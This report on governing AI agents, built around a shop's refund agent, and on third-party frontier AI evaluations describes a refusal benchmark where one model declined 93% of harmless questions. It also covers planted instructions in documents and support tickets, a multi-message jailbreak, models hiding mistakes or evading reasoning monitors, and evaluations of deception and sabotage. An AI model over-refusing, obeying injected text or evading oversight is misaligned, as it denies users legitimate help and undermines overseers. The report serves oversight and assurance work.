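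The scope clause has to cover AI that nobody in the organisation chose. A routine update might add an agent to a help-desk product that the organisation has used for years, and staff may not think of that product as an AI system. Defining the scope by what the software can do is safer than listing products.

The next clause sorts uses by risk. This table gives the British model's four risk levels, with the minimum accuracy for each and the response when a supplier changes the model.

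| Level | Examples | Main controls | Minimum accuracy | If the supplier changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Internal searches, low-stakes summaries | Basic tests, usage logs, light privacy and security checks | 70% | Notify the owner |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | Wider tests, a bias check, light red-teaming, alerts if performance drifts | 85% | Test for regressions and bias |
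| R3, high | Benefits triage, advice with real consequences | Formal validation, thorough red-teaming, a person in the loop | 92% | Pause, revalidate and update the public record |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, services for vulnerable people | Independent assurance, outside audit, a staged release with a kill switch | 95% | Halt until the service has passed revalidation and its senior owner has signed off |

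The organisation should classify each use of a model rather than the model itself, because the same model can write product descriptions in one department and pay refunds in another. In a framework published in November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, similarly suggests that its examiners classify a system by its potential consequences, its agency and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

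The shop could manage with three levels. The lowest would cover text that staff read before anyone uses it. The middle one would cover agents that talk to customers but can't change anything, and the highest would cover agents that move money or open customer records, such as the refund agent.

### Thresholds and controls

The British model requires a service to set its thresholds before launch and to pause if it scores below the minimum. It also sets specific triggers for a pause, such as running costs above 1.5 times the business case, or a drift alert that no one acts on for more than one monitoring cycle.

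The accuracy figures are less useful. If the refund agent counts as R3, it must be right 92% of the time. At 400 small refunds a day, that allows 32 errors a day, and a needless escalation counts the same as a payment to a thief. The model also doesn't specify how many trials to run. A service that gets 95 out of 100 test cases right meets the R4 minimum, though its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. At R4 the team must report that range, but the bottom of the range is allowed to fall below the minimum.

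A good check on any clause is to give two people the same test record and see whether they reach the same decision. The vague clauses below would fail that check.

| Clause | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This policy covers our use of AI. | This policy covers any software that uses a language model and can message a customer, open a customer record or change an order, including features that a supplier adds to software we already use. |
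| Threshold | The agent must be acceptably accurate. | The agent may pay refunds of up to $50 by itself only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of forbidden refunds is below 1%. We fix the number of trials before we start. |
| Control | Staff will exercise appropriate oversight. | If the agent misses that limit, the payment software holds every refund until a member of staff approves it. |
| Model change | We will review significant updates. | If the model version changes, the payment software holds every refund until the new version has passed the full test. |

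Some clauses can't contain a number. Nobody can list in advance every conversation that would count as a serious failure, so the clause on serious failures should name the person who judges each case and require that person to write down the reason for each decision.

### Who may waive a failed test

The British model is unclear about who decides whether to launch. One passage gives a department's Assurance Board the power to approve a launch, but the table of roles makes the service's senior owner accountable for that decision and requires the owner only to consult the board. If the board objects, it isn't obvious whether the owner can launch anyway.

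GitLab instead has a central team check a new model's technical performance, while the team building a feature supplies the test data and answers for the feature's quality. The two teams review the results and decide together. GitLab's lawyers can still reject a model that has passed every technical test, and anyone who requests an urgent evaluation has to accept that risk. The lawyers' veto is a real check because they don't build the feature. The published process has no equivalent veto for a poor test result, no pass mark and no expiry date for approvals. GitLab also judges the process mainly by how quickly reports arrive, which gives testers little reason to ask for more time.

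The shop's head of support may have promised to speed up refunds by January. Suppose the agent pays two forbidden refunds in 473 trials, one more than the limit allows. The head of support might argue that both were freak cases, and might be right. But someone whose target depends on the answer is badly placed to judge, and the finance department would bear the losses. The head of support should make the argument, because they know the cases best, but it should count only if someone who gains nothing from the launch also accepts it.

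This takes some time, and a colleague who signs whatever arrives provides no protection. Banning exceptions would probably be worse, because a threshold can be wrong and staff who have no official way around a rule tend to find an unofficial one. US bank regulators allow limited exceptions, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but they may make an exception for an urgent business need if they add compensating controls, meaning other measures against the same risk. The guidance, from April 2026, leaves out generative AI and agents because they are new and changing fast, according to the OCC, but the idea still transfers well to a refund desk.

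In the British model, only a senior AI Governance Board may lower a minimum score, which keeps the decision away from the team that wants to launch. However, the model sets no time limit, so a minimum lowered for one difficult month could stay lowered for years. The shop's clause might read:

> **Exceptions.** The head of support and the head of finance may together let the agent keep working for up to 14 days after a failed test. They must record which test it failed, why waiting would be worse, and which extra control covers the risk. Neither may sign for the other. The payment software ends the exception on its last day. The two heads may renew it once. Nobody may grant an exception that lets the agent open another customer's record.

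The sentence about the payment software is the most important. Unlike a date in a document, a date in the refund rule takes effect without anyone having to remember it, even if both managers are on holiday.

### What to record, and when an approval ends

CDDO includes a four-point scale for judging a team's evidence. "We have tested this" earns one point. An answer earns all four if it gives the finding, the control, the control's owner and what will prompt a revision. By that standard, a good entry in the shop's log would be: "We found 6 errors in 600 runs on large refunds. The payment software holds refunds over $50 for approval. The head of support owns the queue. This approval ends on 1 June 2027."

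The log should also include failed tests, objections and every exception, so that the shop can see patterns that no single entry would reveal. For example, if it has waived the same test four times in a year, either the threshold or the agent is wrong.

An approval should end on a fixed date, or earlier if one of the retest triggers occurs. The British model requires recertification every quarter at its top levels. That deserves attention in a field where, as *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026) describes, the British government has built up most of its practice around the decision to go live. The shop's clause could be short:

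> **Expiry.** This approval ends six months after the test, or when a retest trigger occurs. If the agent has not passed a new test by then, the payment software holds every refund for approval.

The British model similarly sets a "presumption to pause" whenever a supplier changes a model. It describes this as a rule for all levels, although its table requires only a notification at R1. The policy should also work out in advance what a pause would require. Holding 400 small refunds a day for approval, at three minutes each, would take 20 hours of staff time a day. If the shop has neither arranged for those hours nor kept the old model available, somebody will find a reason not to pause when it needs to.

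### Using a developer's system card

A system card covers dangers that a deployer can't test for itself, such as help with weapons. The deployer can also use it to choose its own tests. For example, if the developer reports that a model sometimes hides a mistake from the user, the shop should add test cases in which a refund fails and check what the agent tells the customer.

Some findings affect the choice of controls. Because Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, a deployer that uses it shouldn't depend on a monitor that reads its reasoning. A business that buys Claude Fable should check how many of its own harmless requests the filters block. The policy should also require staff to record the date of the card they used, since a developer may revise it after release.

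The shop still has to test its own refund policy, tools and approval queue. It may not be buying directly from the developer, since many small businesses buy a finished support agent from a software vendor, which chooses the model and writes most of the harness. The developer's card then covers only one component of the product, and the shop has to ask the vendor about the rest.

### What to ask a supplier for

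The shop should ask for three things in the contract.

- **Notice of changes.** The supplier should give at least 60 days' notice before it replaces a model, which is the minimum Anthropic promises for its public models. The clause should also cover changes to filters and default settings.
- **Test access.** The shop needs the new version while the old one still works, enough capacity to run its 1,500 trials, full logs, and written permission to attack its own agent. Without that permission, the supplier's systems might treat the tests as abuse.
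- **Incident reports.** The supplier should tell the shop about any incident that could affect its agent, within a fixed number of days, with enough detail to write a test.

The contract has to define "incident". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers a starting point ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for all AI). Its ten voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. This definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as paying refunds because of hostile text in a support ticket, so the shop should ask for reports of both kinds of incident.

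An organisation would be unwise to assume that its supplier will report incidents anyway. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations its models had broken into, neither had noticed the break-in. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification.

Small customers will often have to accept a standard contract without negotiation. Even banks have trouble negotiating with suppliers. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), US banking groups asked regulators to take account of bargaining power in banks' dealings with suppliers. The compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026) reports that vendors often refused to share evidence of how they had developed their models, so most banks tested the models' performance instead.

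The policy should state what the shop will do if a supplier refuses. If the shop won't get notice of changes, it can run its must-pass cases every morning and compare the results with the previous day's. If it can't get access to a new version before the switch, it can have staff approve every refund until the tests are finished. The shop shouldn't use a supplier that offers neither notice nor logs for an agent that handles money.

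### Managing with few staff

The British model has two boards, a senior owner, a safety lead, a data protection officer and several other roles, along with eight templates. A business with six employees can't copy that and doesn't need to. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that even bank examiners are to adjust their work to a bank's size and complexity.

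The easiest way to reduce the work is to give the agent less power. If the payment software caps automatic refunds at a total of $100 a day, the owner might reasonably approve the agent after an afternoon of testing, whereas a $5,000 cap would require hundreds of trials.

A small business can also copy the British idea of pre-approved uses, which lets low-risk work start without a special review. The shop could write this in a few lines, saying that staff may use an approved model to draft text or summarise public documents as long as they enter no customer data and a person reads the result.

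The second signature can come from the bookkeeper, who sees the refunds anyway, or from an outside accountant. Loosening a control should require two people, but one person should be able to tighten it immediately. Someone who runs a business alone has no second person to ask, so the simplest rule is to allow no exceptions. If the agent fails the test, the owner approves the refunds until it passes.

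### Should the contract specify the harness?

*The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators and public buyers should specify the harness and treat the model as a replaceable part. A buyer can own the list of approved sources, the rules for passing a case to a person and the required form of an answer, and can rerun the tests whenever the model changes. It can't enforce a promise that "the model will refuse the right things", because the supplier controls the model and can change it.

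Their main example is Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government automatically averaged people's income to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that the method was unlawful and had caused widespread harm. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that the scheme lacked a separate layer that would have made its rules visible, linked them to legal sources and given people a route to a caseworker.

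They tested such a layer on ten models with 146 questions about public services and regulation in South Australia. Without it, refusal rates ranged from 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini to 97.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, a gap of about 96 points. Giving the models documents to search reduced the gap to between 35 and 38 points, and the full harness reduced it to 22. Opus refused 93% of the harmless, low-risk questions without the harness and none with it.

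Robodebt is a weaker example than it first appears, because the averaging method was unlawful. A harness that applied it reliably would still have raised unlawful debts. Visible rules might have led to an earlier challenge, but only if somebody with the power to stop the scheme had read them and acted.

The experiment also gave the harness information from the benchmark's answer key. When the key marked a question as high-risk, or as one to refuse or escalate, the harness could add matching instructions. A real system would need a classifier to identify these questions, and the classifier would make mistakes. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and repeated the analysis on the 103 questions without such hints. The refusal rates still moved closer together, but the models agreed less about which questions to refuse than they had without the harness. Because none of those 103 questions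 called for a refusal, the check can't show whether the harness helps a model refuse the right ones. On every question, the search also favoured the sources that the answer key listed as correct.

The choice of model still mattered inside the harness. The small model GPT-4.1-mini got the best refusal score, 0.87 against 0.80 for Opus. The study's counts imply that GPT-4.1-mini refused 13 of the 16 questions it should have refused and one it should have answered, while Opus refused all 16 and eight it should have answered. The score gives the two kinds of error similar weight, but a regulator worried about dangerous answers might well prefer Opus. The models differed even more in their citations. The harness got both Llama 3.1-8B and Opus to fill in the citation field, and Llama cited a source in 87% of its answers. But on average an automated checker could match only 7% of the citations in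 those answers to supporting evidence, compared with 59% for Opus.

The harness also created a new weakness. When the researchers planted false statements and instructions in six official documents, the harness passed them on as fact in two of 12 runs, against one of 12 for each of the ordinary search set-ups. Both failures came from GPT-5.4-mini, which seems to have treated the documents as reliable because the harness presented them as authoritative. When the researchers added instructions to screen the sources, there were no failures. Twelve runs are too few to compare rates, but the repair supports the researchers' central point because it required no change to the model and a buyer could have made it without the supplier's help.

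A buyer can accept most of the argument without treating models as interchangeable. If the shop buys a finished support agent, its contract should give it the right to read the refund rules, set the limits, export the logs and rerun the tests. The shop's approval should name the exact versions of the model and the harness, and lapse if either changes.

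## Do companies act on test results, and who checks?

If the payment software stopped holding refunds for approval, the shop's staff would soon notice that their approval queue was empty. A frontier developer's customers get no such signal. When an outside tester reports a way around a model's safeguards, the developer may fix the problem, dispute it or do nothing, and people outside the company often can't tell which.

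Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the public record for an answer in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They counted a finding as a possible hazard only if it was adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that developers' own safety frameworks might treat as dangerous.

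| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

Governments did not often act on the findings either. Casper and colleagues found documented cases of policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

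### What counts as a response

The 86% figure depends on a strict definition. To get credit, the company itself had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A developer would get no credit for quietly retraining its model, announcing a stronger filter without mentioning the finding, or thanking the tester and promising to investigate.

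The figure therefore measures only what companies have shown, and they may have done much more. A developer might keep a repair quiet so that attackers don't learn about the weakness, or fix ten related jailbreaks with one new filter without crediting the people who found them. It might also replace the model before anyone asks for a repair. Companies had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out in November.

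Some joint work also improves safeguards without producing a list of findings and fixes. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with AISI from May to August 2025 to test and improve the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the models without guardrails. If AISI found a weakness in June, OpenAI could have fixed it by July, before the public heard of it.

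If companies privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, they acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The public record neither supports nor rules out that possibility.

The study's conclusion about public responses is much firmer. Coders had to judge whether a response was proportionate, and others might have been more generous. But the study would have to be wrong about 65 of the 154 significant findings for companies to have responded publicly to even half of them. A documented response doesn't prove that the fix worked, so companies may have demonstrably fixed fewer than 25 findings.

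Thin reporting probably explains part of the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside assessments mostly reach the public through system cards, which often mention the evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 releases had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may also have run tests that they didn't publish.

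In 2026, after their models attacked real systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both explained publicly and in detail what they had repaired in response. But those failures were already embarrassing and widely known, and a finding in an academic paper puts much less pressure on a company to explain itself.

### What would make a response checkable

An outsider can check a response if the record identifies the finding, the person responsible, the deadline, the repair and the result of a new test. An invented developer might publish this one:

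On 2 March, an outside tester obtained forbidden instructions in 9 of 50 attempts by spreading the request over several messages. The head of safeguards had until 1 April to fix the problem, and a less capable model answered questions on the subject until then. The filter now reads the whole conversation instead of the latest message. On 28 March, the same tester made 200 new attempts, and none succeeded. The developer published a record of the test and the fix on 15 April, leaving out the wording of the attempts.

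With no successes in 200 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5%, compared with an earlier observed rate of 18%. The tester should write new attempts because the developer may have trained the filter on the old ones. Without the temporary restriction, attackers who know the deadline could exploit the weakness until then.

The developer could also reject the finding. If it thinks the instructions are harmless, it can record that reason, and other experts can dispute it. This would still be more useful than silence, because outsiders can't tell from silence whether the company has fixed a problem or forgotten it.

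### How other industries follow up

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up would make companies respond more consistently.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, with either a timetable for acting on it or detailed reasons for refusing. An AI law could likewise require only a written reply, so lawmakers wouldn't have to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

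Drug regulation goes further. After inspecting a factory, the US Food and Drug Administration can give the company a written list of problems, and the company normally has 15 working days to respond. The agency can inspect again and has legal powers to keep unsafe products off the market.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the regulator that inspects American audit firms publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm hasn't addressed them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI would give developers time to fix a weakness and a strong reason to do so.

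Inspectors in these industries mostly agree on how to measure a fault, an advantage that AI lacks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science is ready to support them. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. These gaps are a good reason to be wary of certificates of model safety, but a weaker objection to requiring companies to respond to a specific finding, since a tester can repeat a jailbreak without a general theory of AI risk.

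### What the rules require

American state laws on AI safety mostly require developers to publish their own rules and follow them, rather than to test their models and hold back the ones that fail.

| Rule | A test | A published policy | Following the policy | A change in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No particular test | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer's policy requires one |
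| New York, RAISE Act | No particular test | Yes | Yes | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No particular test | Yes | Yes, with independent audits every year from 2028 | As in California |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | A summary, where needed | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside auditors or evaluators | Not among the announced steps | Minimum standards for internal controls still to come | Not among the announced steps |

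California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report on its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. The law sets no passing score. A company can therefore break the law by continuing past a certain threshold if its framework promises to stop there, but probably not if the framework promises only to "consider" stopping. A developer may rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

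In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) defend the approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. This is a sensible first step, but the checking is still weak. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

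New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own policy, but it is much less useful if the policy promised little.

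The EU's rules are the only ones in the table that cover every step from testing a model to deciding whether to deploy it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to proceeding only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. However, its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well they work. The public may also see less than in California, because developers send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

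The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

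None of the state laws requires a developer to respond to an outside evaluator's finding, the gap Casper and colleagues measured. The laws also don't cover the shop, since they apply to companies that develop frontier models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who sees only the model can't find out whether the company monitors everywhere its staff use the model.

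An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and sees some of its internal systems. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge. By October it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

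OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that its tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
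| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce's staff will get far more than a final version of a model and a deadline. They will be able to read models' raw reasoning, many records from earlier training and tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Even so, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

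Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to similar limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

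The complaint about Slack is serious because staff messages might show that an alarm has been failing for three weeks, while a formal document describes only how monitoring is supposed to work. But reading every message would also expose private conversations and commercial plans unrelated to safety. Evaluators could instead search only the channels of the teams that run the monitors.

Inspectors can get deep access when the law requires it, as it does in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating power plants, and its rules entitle them to "unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. The plant's owner doesn't choose the inspectors or negotiate what they may see. By contrast, each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval.

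*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI accepted scrutiny that no American law required, but it kept control over the scope.

The terms Transluce has published don't oblige OpenAI to change anything in response to the findings. Under those terms, the full, unredacted report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can press for action. The public will have to judge from later announcements whether it does. Transluce's six weeks end in January at the earliest, and Apollo's four months end well into 2027.

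### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator's freedom to publish often depends more on its contract than on its reputation. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. For its broader Frontier Risk Report, METR got non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but did not need their approval to publish.

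*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that exit clauses can let a developer prevent publication altogether. If a company commissions ten assessments and blocks the three that go badly, the public sees seven favourable reports, each of which may be accurate. An exit clause may persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it makes a favourable report much weaker evidence. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter.

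Redactions can cause a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. The right is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

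Money and the hope of future access may influence evaluators even when nobody interferes with their reports. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and the two haven't settled the details. OpenAI will therefore be negotiating the next assessment at about the time it sees the results of this one.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. It sets four conditions: an evaluator has full editorial control, is not owned or governed by any AI company, has no other significant business with the company it evaluates, and accepts no payment that depends on its findings. Applied strictly, the condition on other business would exclude some current evaluators. For example, Anthropic is using the consulting firm Accenture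 as an evaluator, and the two companies have had a large commercial partnership since 2025.

It would be hard to staff the field entirely with people who have no connections to the companies. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. That doesn't discredit the report, but an evaluator who may later want a job at a company has a reason to soften criticism of it. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help.

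Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics might expect these evaluators to exaggerate dangers, while commercial partners might be inclined to play them down. It is better to use several evaluators with different backgrounds than to search for one with no opinions. The open letter asks companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements.

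Even a fully independent evaluator can look at the wrong thing. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. For example, a developer could truthfully advertise an outside assessment of sabotage risk even if nobody had checked how its model treats people applying for benefits. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes a related point in its title. Outsiders will learn little from Transluce's six weeks in OpenAI's offices unless the report explains what Transluce tested, how, and what it could not examine.

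### Security, delay and confidentiality

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting what outsiders can see and publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and asks that they be secure. Each evaluator with access to a model without safeguards is another organisation that attackers could break into. Evaluators can also make mistakes, as some of the hacking incidents of 2026 showed.

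The pilots reduce this danger by having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, which protects the model weights better than sending a copy elsewhere. But the developer then controls the computers, so the evaluators need a way to keep their own record of what they asked for and received.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Anthropic says that some of its safety evidence could help malicious users, and that other information, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Publishing a working jailbreak would be irresponsible, but the case for withholding a failure rate, or the fact that a company missed its own deadline, is weaker because neither would help an attacker much.

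OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before they publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies time to do this, often 90 days. The period needs a fixed end, as it has for American audit firms, because a developer could otherwise delay a report indefinitely by not fixing the problem.

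A slow assessment can also delay a release. Apollo's assessment takes four months, and Anthropic has been releasing new versions of Claude Fable faster than that. Requiring a study of that length for each version would force a developer to release far fewer models or let evaluators examine an outdated one. It would be more practical for embedded evaluators to study the developer's monitoring and testing continuously, and for a shorter set of tests to decide each release. Outsiders would need to check those tests too. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's 2025 policy clause by clause and gave it half marks for outside checking, because Anthropic would publish key materials but didn't require anyone outside the company to repeat its evaluations.

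*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the evaluators' full report, including confidential information, to the company and to a public oversight body that would make sure the company carries out any repairs. Everyone else would get a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. This would be a large improvement on a system card that only mentions outside testing, provided that the oversight body had enough staff to follow up and the power to make the company act.

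A business that uses the model would also receive the findings relevant to its own system, without trade secrets such as how the developer trained the model. A shop, for example, could learn whether hostile text in a support ticket can redirect its agent. To use that result in its own approval, it would need the exact versions of the model and the harness that the evaluators tested.
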